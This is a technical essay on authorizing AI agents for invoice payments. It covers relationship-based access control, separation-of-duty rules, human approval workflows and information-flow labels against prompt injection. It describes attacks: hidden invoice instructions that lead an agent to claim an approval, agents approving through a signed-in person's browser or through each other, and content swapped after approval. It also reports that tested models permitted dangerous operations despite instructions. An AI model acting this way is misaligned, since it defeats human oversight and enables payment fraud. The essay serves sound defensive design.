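Cedar and OPA leave storing the action history to another component. A relationship-based access control system stores part of that history as facts of the form "user has relation to object" and answers questions by following the links between them. The best-known example is Google's Zanzibar, which controls access to Calendar, Drive, YouTube and other services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system held more than two trillion facts and served over 10 million queries a second. OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source systems based on the same design.

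Pang and colleagues write each fact, or relation tuple, as `object#relation@user`. The fact that Dana entered INV-7 becomes `invoice:INV-7#enterer@user:dana`. A fact can name a set of users instead of a single user, such as everyone with the relation `member` to a group. To check whether a user has a given relation to an object, Zanzibar looks for a direct fact and follows any sets it finds, including groups inside groups. Administrators can define new relations from existing ones by union, intersection and exclusion.

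### A1 acts for Dana

OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends that each agent have its own identity and that the link to its user be an explicit relation, which an administrator can revoke. In OpenFGA's syntax, the payment rules could look like this:

```text
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type user
  relations
    define delegate: [agent]

type department
  relations
    define payer: [user]
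    define payment_agent: [agent]
    define can_pay: payer or (payment_agent and delegate from payer)

type invoice
  relations
    define department: [department]
    define enterer: [user]
    define conflicted: enterer or delegate from enterer
    define can_release: can_pay from department but not conflicted
```

The square brackets show which types a stored fact may name. As OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* explains, `X from Y` follows a link to another object, so `delegate from payer` means every agent that is a delegate of some payer. Because `can_pay` uses `and`, an agent can pay only if the department has approved it for payments and it acts for a person who may pay.

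Suppose the department has approved A2 and B1 for payments but uses A1 only for data entry. The stored facts are:

```text
department:finance#payer@user:dana
department:finance#payer@user:omar
department:finance#payment_agent@agent:A2
department:finance#payment_agent@agent:B1
user:dana#delegate@agent:A1
user:dana#delegate@agent:A2
user:omar#delegate@agent:B1
invoice:INV-7#department@department:finance
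invoice:INV-7#enterer@user:dana
```

Dana can release payments, but A1 cannot release any because it is not a payment agent. An approved agent also cannot release a payment if its user is not a payer.

### R1 as an exclusion

The last two lines of the model express R1. `conflicted` covers everyone who entered the invoice and all their agents, and `but not` removes them from the people and agents who could otherwise pay it. The table traces a `can_release` check on INV-7 for two agents.

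| Question | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which department does INV-7 belong to? | Finance | Finance |
| Is the agent a payment agent there? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a delegate of a payer? | Yes, of Dana | Yes, of Omar |
| Is it a delegate of someone who entered INV-7? | Yes, of Dana | No |
| Result | Refused | Allowed |

B1 still needs the approval that R3 requires, which this model does not cover.

Like a Cedar `forbid` rule, an exclusion blocks nothing if the fact it depends on is missing. Without the `enterer` fact, `conflicted` is empty and A2 can pay. The program that records invoices should therefore write the `enterer` fact first and the link to the department second. Nobody can release the payment until the department link exists, so a crash between the two writes blocks the payment.

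Restricting `enterer` to users also matters. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* suggests allowing agents wherever a model already allows users, and its example lets either be the `reporter` of an issue. That works for ordinary permissions, but if the finance department did the same with `enterer`, it could record A1 as the `enterer` of INV-7. Because A2 is not a delegate of A1, A2 could then pay the invoice for Dana.

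### Helpers and shared agents

As in Datalog, a relation that refers to itself can trace A1's helper, A3, back to Dana:

```text
type user
  relations
    define assigned: [agent]
    define delegate: assigned or delegate from assigned

type agent
  relations
    define started: [agent]
    define delegate: started or delegate from started
```

The model needs separate names for direct and indirect links because OpenFGA accepts only a directly stored relation after `from`. With these definitions, R1 excludes A3 from paying an invoice that Dana entered, however many agents there are between Dana and A3.

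Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, use the same kind of chain to add agents to existing OpenFGA models without changing what people may do. They also require the agent to have an active session in the right part of the organization, such as one project. They prove that if agent a may perform action r on object o, then there is a person u such that:

- u may perform r on o;
- a chain of valid delegations leads from u to a;
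- a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The proof does not require u to be the person who made the request, which matters when several people share an agent. In *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents*, a developer who signs as nate describes watching one agent handle files belonging to eight people, for four requesters, in under a minute. Suppose A9 works for both Omar, who may release payments, and an intern, who may not. If the intern asks A9 to pay INV-7, the check succeeds because Omar has the right permission. The payment model above has the same gap.

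The enforcement point can close it by taking the requester from the verified token and making three checks. When Omar makes the request, they are:

```text
check(user:omar, can_release,   invoice:INV-7)
check(agent:A9,  delegate,      user:omar)
check(agent:A9,  payment_agent, department:finance)
```

All three checks must succeed, and the first one fails for the intern. Separate checks also avoid a false refusal when Dana and Omar share an agent. Under the single check, that agent could never pay Dana's invoices, even when acting for Omar.

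Shared agents also complicate revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path to it remains valid. If Dana shared A9 with Omar and an administrator then removed her link, A9 could still work for Omar, but the second check would stop any task it was still running for Dana.

Researchers disagree about how well Zanzibar suits such chains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that Zanzibar handles stable structures such as organization charts very well, but does not natively model delegation chains that agents build as they work. Ibrahim and Li, however, build such chains by writing new facts during the task. Their approach is enough for R1, which depends only on which person is at the start of the chain. Requiring each agent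 to pass on less authority than it received would be harder, and Ibrahim and Li leave the definition of "less" to whoever writes the rules for a particular field.

In Ibrahim and Li's largest test, modelled on Google Drive, adding facts about agents, sessions and delegations raised the median time for a check by 30 percent, to just under 7 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The tests covered access to documents and chat channels, so they don't show how long it would take to check an exclusion like R1.

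### The Chinese Wall

R1 looks back at one earlier action on one invoice. The Chinese Wall, which Brewer and Nash formalized in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), looks back at everything a person has read. It comes from financial consulting, where someone who knows one bank's plans should not advise a rival bank. A consultant may start with any client, but after reading that client's confidential data may no longer read its competitors'. Person p may read the files of client c if:

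for every client d whose files p has read, d = c or d does not compete with c.

Suppose Dana's company also keeps the books of Alpha Bank, its rival Beta Bank, and Gamma Oil. Dana may work for any of them until she has read confidential files. In OpenFGA:

```text
type client
  relations
    define competitor: [client]
    define consultant: [user]
    define has_read: [user]
    define exposed: has_read or delegate from has_read
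    define walled_off: exposed from competitor
    define can_read: (consultant or delegate from consultant) but not walled_off
```

Initially, the graph records that Dana is a consultant to all three clients and that the two banks are competitors. It has no `has_read` facts.

1. A1 asks to read Alpha's files for Dana. Nobody has read Beta's files, so the check succeeds.
2. Before A1 receives any data, the enforcement point writes `client:alpha_bank#has_read@user:dana`.
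3. A2 asks to read Beta's files for Dana. The check follows the link from Beta to its competitor Alpha, finds that Dana has read Alpha's files, and refuses.
4. A2 asks to read Gamma's files. Gamma has no competitor among the clients, so the check succeeds, and the enforcement point writes another fact.

If the enforcement point skipped step 2, A2's request for Beta's files would succeed. A check only reads the graph, so the enforcement point has to make sure the graph contains a fact for each permitted read. A second read of Alpha's files needs no new fact because the first fact is still there. Over time, the graph becomes a form of action history that records which clients each person has worked with.

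The `has_read` facts must outlast the task's permissions, as must the record of who entered an invoice. To revoke a task's permissions when it ends, OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* recommends deleting all facts associated with it. If that included the `has_read` facts, Dana could read Alpha's files on Monday and Beta's on Tuesday.

Two first reads can also arrive together, as in the race that Bui and colleagues describe, so the check and the write must be a single atomic step. Zanzibar's clients can use a lock tuple, an ordinary fact that they read before making changes. Zanzibar saves the changes only if nobody has modified the lock tuple since. Pang and colleagues use one lock per object, which would not help here because Alpha and Beta are separate objects. Both reads have to use the same lock, for instance one that covers Dana and the whole group of competing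 banks.

The wall can also fail when information travels through another agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two agents that each read a permitted data set and a third that combines the results. If Omar's agent B1 reads Beta's files and sends A1 a summary, the graph contains no link between Dana and Beta. Brewer and Nash limited such leaks by barring anyone who can read one client's confidential data from writing to another client's files. The enforcement point would have to treat B1's summary as Beta's data and apply the wall when A1 receives it.

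### Consistency tokens and stale facts

Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's facts around the world so that checks can use a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. For example, suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a check uses facts from before the removal, Bob can read the new text.

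Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens, which Pang and colleagues call zookies. When someone is about to save new text, the application requests a token containing a timestamp and stores it with the text. Later checks include the token, and Zanzibar answers them using facts at least as recent as the timestamp. In the example, the token for Charlie's text is newer than Bob's removal, so the check must account for the removal. Most checks can still use a nearby copy because most documents haven't changed in the last few seconds.

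Stale facts can also lead to violations of R1. Suppose Dana entered INV-7 last week, and Omar corrects a mistake in it at 10:00:00, so both now count as having entered it. Two seconds later, B1 asks to pay the invoice on Omar's behalf. A check that uses facts from 9:59:59 finds only Dana and allows the payment. This can happen without an attacker, and Tallam likewise warns that a relationship change that spreads too slowly can expose data during normal operation.

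SpiceDB's version of the token is the ZedToken. According to AuthZed, which develops SpiceDB, a program can keep the token it receives after writing a fact and send it with the next check, using the `at_least_as_fresh` setting. The invoice program would store the token from Omar's correction on INV-7 and send it when B1 asks to pay. Without a token, the default setting is optimised for speed, and SpiceDB forum member j says the delay can be up to a few seconds.

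A token guarantees only that the check includes facts up to a certain moment. If another program added Omar as an enterer but didn't update the token on INV-7, B1's check could miss him. Before changing content, Google's applications use a different check that carries no token and always uses the latest facts. That check is the better model for payments, since a payment is also a change and is hard to undo.

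OpenFGA has no such token yet, though *Query Consistency Modes* mentions that a future release may include a similar feature. Its cache is off by default, so every check queries the database. If an operator turns the cache on, the department should send payment checks with `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY`, which skips the cache. OpenFGA warns that always using this mode significantly affects performance, but a finance department can use it only for payments. Two calls that arrive together can still race even if both checks use the latest facts, so R2 still needs its reservation.

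### Amounts, dates and counts

Zanzibar's facts say nothing about how much or how long ago. Dana either has the relation `enterer` to INV-7 or does not. OpenFGA adds conditions, which are small formulas attached to a fact. The fact counts only when its formula is true. For R2, each edit of a vendor record could create a fact that expires:

```text
type vendor
  relations
    define recent_editor: [user with edit_window]
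    define conflicted: recent_editor or delegate from recent_editor

condition edit_window(edited_at: timestamp, window: duration, current_time: timestamp) {
  current_time < edited_at + window
}
```

When A1 edits V-12 for Dana, the enforcement point stores her as a `recent_editor`, with the time of the edit and a 720-hour (30-day) window. The invoice also needs a link to its vendor, and `can_release` needs a second exclusion that follows this link. A matching relation for recent payments would cover cases where the payment comes before the edit.

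OpenFGA expects `current_time` to come with each check, and the enforcement point should supply it, not the agent.

The window can also end too early when a user repeats an edit. Pang and colleagues identify a fact by its object, relation and user alone, so there can be only one `recent_editor` fact for Dana and V-12. If Dana edits V-12 on 1 September and again on 25 September, the enforcement point has to replace the old date. If it only checks that the fact exists, the 30 days run from the first edit, and she can pay V-12 in early October.

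Counting is harder because a check only tests whether a particular user belongs to a set. It cannot count the members or determine whether they include anyone besides Dana and Omar, which is the information R3 needs about approvers. Ibrahim and Li say they do not claim a general counting operator. For approval by several people, they suggest that a trusted component verify the approvals before it adds the delegation. OpenFGA's example of a limit on tool calls also relies on the program that requests the check to supply the number of calls so far.

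The usual solution is to divide the work between a relationship system and a policy engine:

| Part of the decision | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Which person an agent acts for | Relationship system |
| R1 | Relationship system, as an exclusion |
| R2 | Relationship system with a dated condition, or Cedar or Rego with the date of the last action |
| The 10,000-euro limit in R3 | Cedar or Rego, with the amount from the invoice record |
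| An independent approver for R3 | Cedar or Rego, with the list of approvers |

The enforcement point can query both systems and run the call only if both allow it. Or it can pass the relationship result to the policy engine as another attribute, but then the rule must refuse a payment when that attribute is missing.

For a department with three agents, a relationship system is probably more than R1 to R3 require. An `entered_by` field and a register of agents contain the same facts, with one fewer system to keep up to date. A relationship system becomes more useful when agents start their own helpers, or when many applications need to check who acts for whom.

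## Requiring a second person's approval

Cedar or Rego can test whether INV-7's approvers include someone independent, but when B1 first tries to pay the invoice for Omar, nobody has approved it yet. With a flat refusal, B1 would get the same response A2 got when it tried to pay for Dana. But Dana can never release this payment, while Omar only needs a colleague to check it first. If B1's model can't distinguish the two cases, B1 may abandon a genuine invoice.

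R3 therefore needs a third outcome besides allow and deny, in which the engine holds the call, asks a person, and then decides. McGuinness's *Authorization denied is no longer enough* describes AARM, a scheme that resolves each agent action to allow, deny, modify, step-up or defer. Step-up waits for a human's approval, and defer waits for more context. The finance department should also keep step-up and defer separate, because if the invoice database is down and `entered_by` is missing, a manager's approval can't replace the value the engine needs.

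### Obligations in XACML and AuthZEN

XACML handles such cases with obligations. webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?* explains that a rule can attach an obligation to either a permit or a denial. An enforcement point that cannot fulfil an obligation on a permit must refuse access. For Omar's payment, the engine would return a permit with an obligation to obtain an independent approval. An enforcement point that acted on the permit but ignored the obligation would send the 48,000 euros without that approval.

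AuthZEN is a newer effort by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. Its Authorization API defines the messages between an enforcement point and a policy engine, so a company can combine products from different vendors. The Foundation's members approved version 1.0 as a final specification in January 2026 (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). The engine's response contains a true-or-false `decision` and can include a `context` object, whose contents the specification doesn't define. The engine can put an obligation there, but version 1.0 has no rule for what the enforcement point must do with it.

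Two extensions are meant to fill this gap. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists both as working-group drafts, so their details may change. The draft on obligations requires an enforcement point to perform every obligation it receives. It also lets the two sides establish beforehand which obligation types they both support. Gazitt (2026) had called for this in *Obligations and Advices*, on the group's mailing list. The group's *Call notes* from March 2026 mention "human in the loop" as a possible standard type.

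In the other draft, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), the engine denies the payment by returning false and indicates that someone can request approval. An enforcement point that doesn't support the extension therefore blocks the payment. After the approval, the enforcement point must request a new decision from the engine, whereas a permit with an obligation could lead it to pay based on a decision made hours earlier. Both differences make the denial-based approach safer for payments.

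### INV-7 from request to payment

Suppose that Ines, a manager, has had no part in INV-7 and has permission to approve payments. Under McGuinness's draft, Omar's payment would go through these steps:

1. At 10:00 on Thursday, B1 proposes `release_payment` for INV-7. The enforcement point sends the engine a request with Omar as the subject.
2. The engine finds that R1 and R2 allow the payment but that R3 lacks an approval. It returns a denial that an approval could reverse:

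```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-301",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "payment_over_10000",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-08T10:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

3. The enforcement point has until 10:10 to file a request with an approval service. It includes the evaluation identifier, which the service uses to check that the request matches the call the engine refused.
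4. The service creates a task with the status "pending" and returns a handle for it. The enforcement point tells B1's model that the payment is waiting, so B1 can continue with other bills.
5. The service chooses an approver. It starts with everyone who may approve payments, removes Dana, Omar and anyone else involved, and notifies Ines.
6. Ines signs in, reviews the payment and approves it. The service changes the status to "approved" and issues a signed approval with an expiry time.
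7. The enforcement point sends the engine a new request with the approval attached. The engine evaluates it under the current rules and data.
8. If the engine allows the call, the enforcement point reserves the payment, marks the approval as used and calls the payment tool.

The draft standardizes the messages but leaves the choice of approver to the approval service. The enforcement point can check the task's status every few seconds at first and then about once a minute, or it can wait for a notification. The handle remains valid after a restart, so Ines can take until Friday to answer without B1 having to keep running. If she never answers, the task expires and the payment stays blocked.

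The engine can still refuse the payment in step 7. If B1 changed V-12's bank account for Omar at noon, R2 now forbids him to pay V-12, even if Ines has approved the payment. The draft has separate reason codes for such refusals, so that the enforcement point can make a new request if the approval has expired and stop trying if current policy forbids the action.

The history needs no reservation while Ines decides. A reservation would stop Omar from editing V-12 until she answered. Without one, he can edit V-12, but if he does, the second check refuses his payment.

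### Conditions for a valid approval

In step 7, the engine should accept an approval only if all of these conditions hold:

```text
the approval service signed the approval
the approver personally signed in and approved this payment
the approver has permission to approve payments
the approver is not the person releasing the payment
the approver did not enter or change the invoice
the approver did not edit the vendor record in the past 30 days
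the invoice and bank details match those the approver saw
the approval has not expired, and nobody has revoked it
no earlier payment has used the approval
```

McGuinness's draft requires the approval service to check whether the approver is eligible, including under any limits on self-approval and separation-of-duty rules. Existing products send approval requests to different people. In the examples in Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, an agent asks its own user to approve actions such as booking a trip. For INV-7, that user would be Omar, whose approval doesn't satisfy R3. Frontegg's *Requests* describes a product that pauses the agent's action until an administrator or designated approver reviews it. This can satisfy R3 if the department prevents both Dana and Omar from approving INV-7.

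The engine has to check the approver's independence again just before the payment. Suppose Ines approves INV-7 at 11:00 and changes V-12's bank account at 11:30. She was independent when she approved the payment, but now she has also chosen where the money goes. The wording in R3 is "no earlier part", so the department should count everything up to the moment of payment, including anything after the approval.

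### Changes after approval

Approving the exact arguments of the tool call isn't enough for INV-7, because the only argument is the invoice number. If someone changed the amount from 48,000 to 84,000 euros after Ines approved the payment, the call would still be `release_payment` for INV-7.

Jing found the same weakness in the command-control system whose ledger lost records under simultaneous writes. That system divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor runs it and an auditor later reviews the record. The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a human, and it treats silence as a refusal. Jing tested eight variants on 313 cases:

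| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Normal tasks | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations in disguise | 122 |
| Changes after approval and misuse of approvals | 31 |
| Faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

An early version checked only that the executor was carrying out the approved request. If the request was to run a script, an attacker could get approval for a harmless script and then replace its contents. Jing's fix records the file's digest at approval. The digest is a short value computed from the file's contents, and it changes if they change. The executor computes it again just before running the file.

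Two of the eight variants differ only in whether the executor makes this check. Adding it raised the number of post-approval changes blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 cases (61.3 to 90.3 percent). Jing also carried out seven such attacks against a decoy file. Two deleted the file before the repair, and none ran after it. The most complete variant adds an operating-system sandbox, which accounts for much of the study's overall fall in successful attacks but did not change this result.

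For a payment, the invoice number is like the script's name and the invoice record is like its contents, so the approval should cover the amount, the vendor and the bank account. McGuinness's draft allows this without a separate digest. By default, an approval applies only to the original subject, resource, action and relevant context, including any properties attached to them. If the department sends the amount and account number as properties of INV-7, the approval stops matching when either changes. The enforcement point must read both values again for the second check, because resending the old ones would hide the change. The payment tool must then pay the approved amount to the approved account, even if the payment waits overnight in a queue.

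*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents, built at Amazon, that applies the same idea to software builds. An agent may edit a Makefile (a file of build commands), but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash, or digest, of the exact bytes the human read in the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts its commands call. If any of these change, the runtime won't run the build until a human approves it again. The finance department should likewise include V-12's bank details in the approval, even though they are stored outside the invoice.

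### Approvals that work only once

An L3M approval remains valid for any number of builds as long as the bytes don't change. That is convenient for builds, but if payment approvals worked the same way, B1 could use Ines's approval to pay INV-7 twice.

Jing's system originally had this fault and blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, it blocked all of them. The fault was hard to find because the log entry for a reused approval looked normal. It was discovered only when a test repeated an action with an approval that should no longer have worked. The department can check for the fault in a test system by paying an invoice and then submitting the same approval again.

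The executor now records that an approval has been used. If a separate clean-up step did this and failed, the approval would remain usable without anyone noticing. For payments, it is natural to record the use in the transaction that reserves the payment, so that two simultaneous calls cannot both use one approval. If the payment tool times out, the approval should stay marked as used, and the enforcement point can retry with the same call identifier without asking Ines again.

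McGuinness's draft requires approvals to expire. McGuinness expects an approval typically to cover a whole class of later requests, arguing that this can spare a busy agent many rounds of denial and approval. Broad approvals are reasonable for reading a set of documents, but for payments, an approval such as "Omar may pay V-12 this month" would defeat R3, because nobody else would look at the individual invoices. The department has to add the single-use condition itself and keep the time limit short. The approval in the draft's example lasts four hours.

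Jing's results come from a single-author preprint, and most record what the gate decided, not what happened when a command ran. They are good evidence that an approval needs to cover the final contents and work only once, but they don't show how well people judge what they approve, because Jing did not test human approvers. The study also excluded agents that collude to break the rules.

### Agents that approve for people

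B1's model could write "Ines approved this" in its request, and a hidden instruction in an invoice could prompt it to. The engine must ignore such text and accept only an approval from the approval service. Under McGuinness's draft, the engine must also check that the approval belongs to this caller and this payment, so knowing an approval's identifier is not enough to use it. The draft also advises enforcement points not to pass approval identifiers to agents and forbids showing the approver's review link to anyone who isn't authorized to approve.

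An agent might still reach the approval page through a person's account. For example, an agent that can use Ines's browser could click "approve" while she is signed in. The approval service can prevent this by requiring something the agent can't do, such as touching a physical security key.

Jing quotes a warning from the company Kovrr that people cannot approve their own requests but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Tracing each agent to the person responsible for it catches this when both agents act for Dana. It fails when the approving agent acts for Ines, because the engine would attribute the approval to her, and she is independent, even though she never saw the invoice.

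Attributing an agent's actions to a person makes R1 and R2 stricter but R3 weaker. The department should therefore accept approvals only directly from people. Jing also cites Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. The second agent may catch mistakes, but it doesn't satisfy R3.

### Models as reviewers

When L3M can neither undo a tool call's effects nor limit them in advance, it has a model review the call. The reviewer reads the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's stated reason, then returns "safe" or "wild". The agent can go ahead with a safe call. If the call is wild, the agent can choose another method, withdraw, or defend the call to the reviewer, normally for one more round. A human decides only if the agent and reviewer still disagree. If no human is present, L3M rejects the call by default.

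Eisenach and colleagues prove that a reviewed call runs only after a safe verdict or a human's approval, but they don't prove that the verdict is right. They describe the review as an additional defence and warn that the reason the agent gives may leave out where a value came from. This could also mislead a human reviewer who relies on that reason. For INV-7, a "safe" verdict would allow the payment without a second person having seen the invoice. A model could check invoices before they reach Ines, but R3 still requires her approval.

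Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace outside enforcement. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were instructed to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each then judged 150 of the cases five times. The models permitted openly dangerous operations in 349 of 447 readable decisions (78.1 percent).

That figure probably overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would answer its own question. One model never refused anything, so it scored 100 percent, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7 percent of its calls. The figure measures how often an operation could go ahead with nobody independent to answer, which is a good reason to put the approval step outside the model.

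The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, even at the setting meant to minimize random variation. If a model reviewed payments this inconsistently, an agent could get a bad invoice approved by resubmitting it.

### Approval fatigue

Ines may also approve a payment without reading it, especially if she receives dozens of requests a day. NHIMG's *AI agents can replace approve all access reviews with evidence* describes managers who have too little information or time and tend to approve everything. It is weak evidence about payments because it covers periodic reviews of employees' access and gives no measurements, but the risk is plausible.

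The number of approval requests depends partly on whether the model or a policy rule determines when one is needed. On the normal tasks in Jing's test, Claude Opus 5 requested confirmation in 28.0 percent of calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7 percent. If the finance department left this to the model, Ines could spend much of her day confirming harmless actions. R3 requires her approval only for payments above 10,000 euros. Raising the limit would reduce her workload further, but more payments would go out without an independent check.

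She also needs to see what the payment will do. Eisenach and colleagues show the human what a call will do instead of a command they would have to decipher. For INV-7, the approval page should show the amount, the vendor, the destination account, any recent change to that account, and the names of Dana and Omar. The approval service should take these from the business records, because B1's summary could repeat a false claim from the invoice.

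The department can measure how carefully its approvers read by occasionally sending them a test invoice with a known fault, such as a bank account that doesn't match the vendor's record. The payment application must reject these invoices even if someone approves them. If Ines and her colleagues approve most of the test invoices, the department needs to send them fewer requests or give them more time.

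## Tracking where a tool call's arguments came from

Even if Ines approves a payment and Omar releases it, the money can go to an account that only Dana chose. Suppose the department lets `release_payment` take a second argument, `account`, for vendors that have changed banks. On Monday, A1 enters INV-7 for Dana and adds a note with a new account number for V-12. On Thursday, B1 reads the invoice for Omar, copies the account number from the note and proposes the payment. The approval page shows Ines the number next to B1's summary of the note, and she approves.

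All three rules allow this because Omar did not enter the invoice, nobody edited V-12's record, and Ines was not involved earlier. Three people acted, but Dana's side supplied the only evidence for where the money should go. Dana may be a fraudster, or A1 may have copied the number from a forged email. Neither would show up in the action history, which records who performed each action but not what information led to it.

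The missing information is provenance, the record of which inputs influenced a value or an action. A policy engine can search that record directly or use taint labels, which are marks that software puts on data from an untrusted or restricted source and copies to anything it derives from that data.

The department could block this route by removing the `account` argument and always paying the account in the vendor record. But Dana may have entered that account too, and R2 does not stop Omar from paying it.

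### How a label travels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything an agent reads. Its simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". A richer version labels each piece of data with the set of people who may have written it, and combined data gets the union of the sets:

label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

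With these sets, Thursday's payment would go as follows:

1. Omar tells B1 to pay INV-7. His instruction gets the label {Omar}.
2. B1 reads the invoice. The amount, the vendor and the note all have the label {Dana}, because A1 wrote them for her.
3. The agent program adds the invoice to the conversation, whose label becomes {Dana, Omar}.
4. The model reads the conversation and proposes the payment. Its output inherits the label of everything it read, so the call and both arguments get {Dana, Omar}.
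5. The policy engine checks the labels before the tool runs. A rule that nobody who entered an invoice may influence the destination account refuses the call.

If the engine allowed the call, the tool's result and any data the tool changed would get the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. An agent that read the payment record next month would also inherit Dana's label.

The refusal in step 5 is correct, but the engine would also refuse a legitimate payment. If B1 had ignored the note and taken the account from V-12's record, the argument would still have Dana's label, because B1 had read her invoice. B1 has to read an invoice to pay it, so the rule would block payment of every invoice Dana enters.

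### When everything has every label

This is over-tainting, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "label creep". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the end result "label explosion", where every piece of data has every label and tracking becomes pointless. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a value through the code, but a language model mixes all its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the only safe assumption at present is that the output may depend on all of that input. Even if B1 copies the right account from the vendor record, the note could have influenced which record B1 opened.

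Label checks make an agent fail many more tasks like this one. In tests by Costa and colleagues on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, a plain agent completed 98.8 percent of the tasks without label checks and 37.5 percent with them. Many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much as B1 must act on an invoice that someone else wrote.

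FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns text that would add a new label to the conversation, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. FIDES then substitutes the real value, which keeps its own label. If B1 chose the variable that held the note's account number, the engine would find the label {Dana} only on that argument. If B1 chose the variable from the vendor record, the label would name whoever maintains the record. The agent completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks with hiding and label checks on.

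When the agent needs to know what the hidden text contains, FIDES can query a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model's answer inherits the labels of the text it read. *SPA* (2026) applies the same rule so that the quarantined model can't be used to remove a bad label. *SPA* also labels each step with the data that determined whether it would run. This would matter if Dana's note contained no account number but led B1 to pay a bill it would otherwise have held.

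FIDES allows one relaxation that is dangerous for payments. The planner can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy may then accept that answer even though it came from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction. But if the question is "Has V-12 really changed banks?", Dana needs only a "yes" based on her note.

Other researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced a call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score and passes the label on only where the content contributed to the new text. In a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 percent of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past a FIDES-style rule, but with so few calls the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. An estimate like this could help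 decide which payments a person should look at first, but it is a weak basis for releasing 48,000 euros because a fraudster can try again after a refusal.

### CaMeL, FIDES and ActGov

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the planning model away from untrusted data altogether. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that the planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. For Omar's request, the program might be:

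```text
invoice = read_invoice("INV-7")
account = quarantined_model("Find the bank account", invoice.note)
release_payment("INV-7", account)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records what each variable depends on. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has a tag for its sources and another for the people who may read it, and the interpreter checks policies on these tags when the program calls a tool. Dana's note cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The note can still supply a false account number, but the interpreter has recorded that `account` came from `invoice.note`, so a policy can block the payment.

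*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model sort each argument's origin into one of a few fixed categories, and ordinary code then applies the rules to those categories. Before deployment, the Z3 solver searches every combination of categories for one that would break a stated safety requirement. This search cannot detect when the model chooses the wrong category at runtime. If A1's note looked like a letter from V-12, the model might record the account number as the vendor's own, and the rules would allow the wrong payment even though the code applied them correctly.

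| System | How an argument gets its label | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | An interpreter follows each variable through the program | The labels on tool results, the interpreter and the user's request |
| FIDES | The planner combines the labels of everything the model read, or keeps a hidden variable's own label | The labels on tool results, the planner, the agent's configuration and the user's messages |
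| ActGov | A model chooses from fixed categories | The model's choice, the tool descriptions and the user's request |

All three systems trust the user, because their designers wanted to protect an honest user from prompt injection by outsiders. Separation of duty also has to guard against misuse by the user. If the finance department labelled everything its own staff wrote as "trusted", Dana's note would pass every check, so the labels for R1 to R3 need to name individual people.

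FIDES began as research, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists only two integrity labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", so a department that wanted to use sets of writers as labels would apparently have to add them itself.

CaMeL's results depend heavily on the model and the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it in systems where one agent delegates to others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks succeeded because a value can lose its provenance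 when one agent passes it to another as part of an instruction. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends such values separately with their labels attached, and it blocked every attack. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed.

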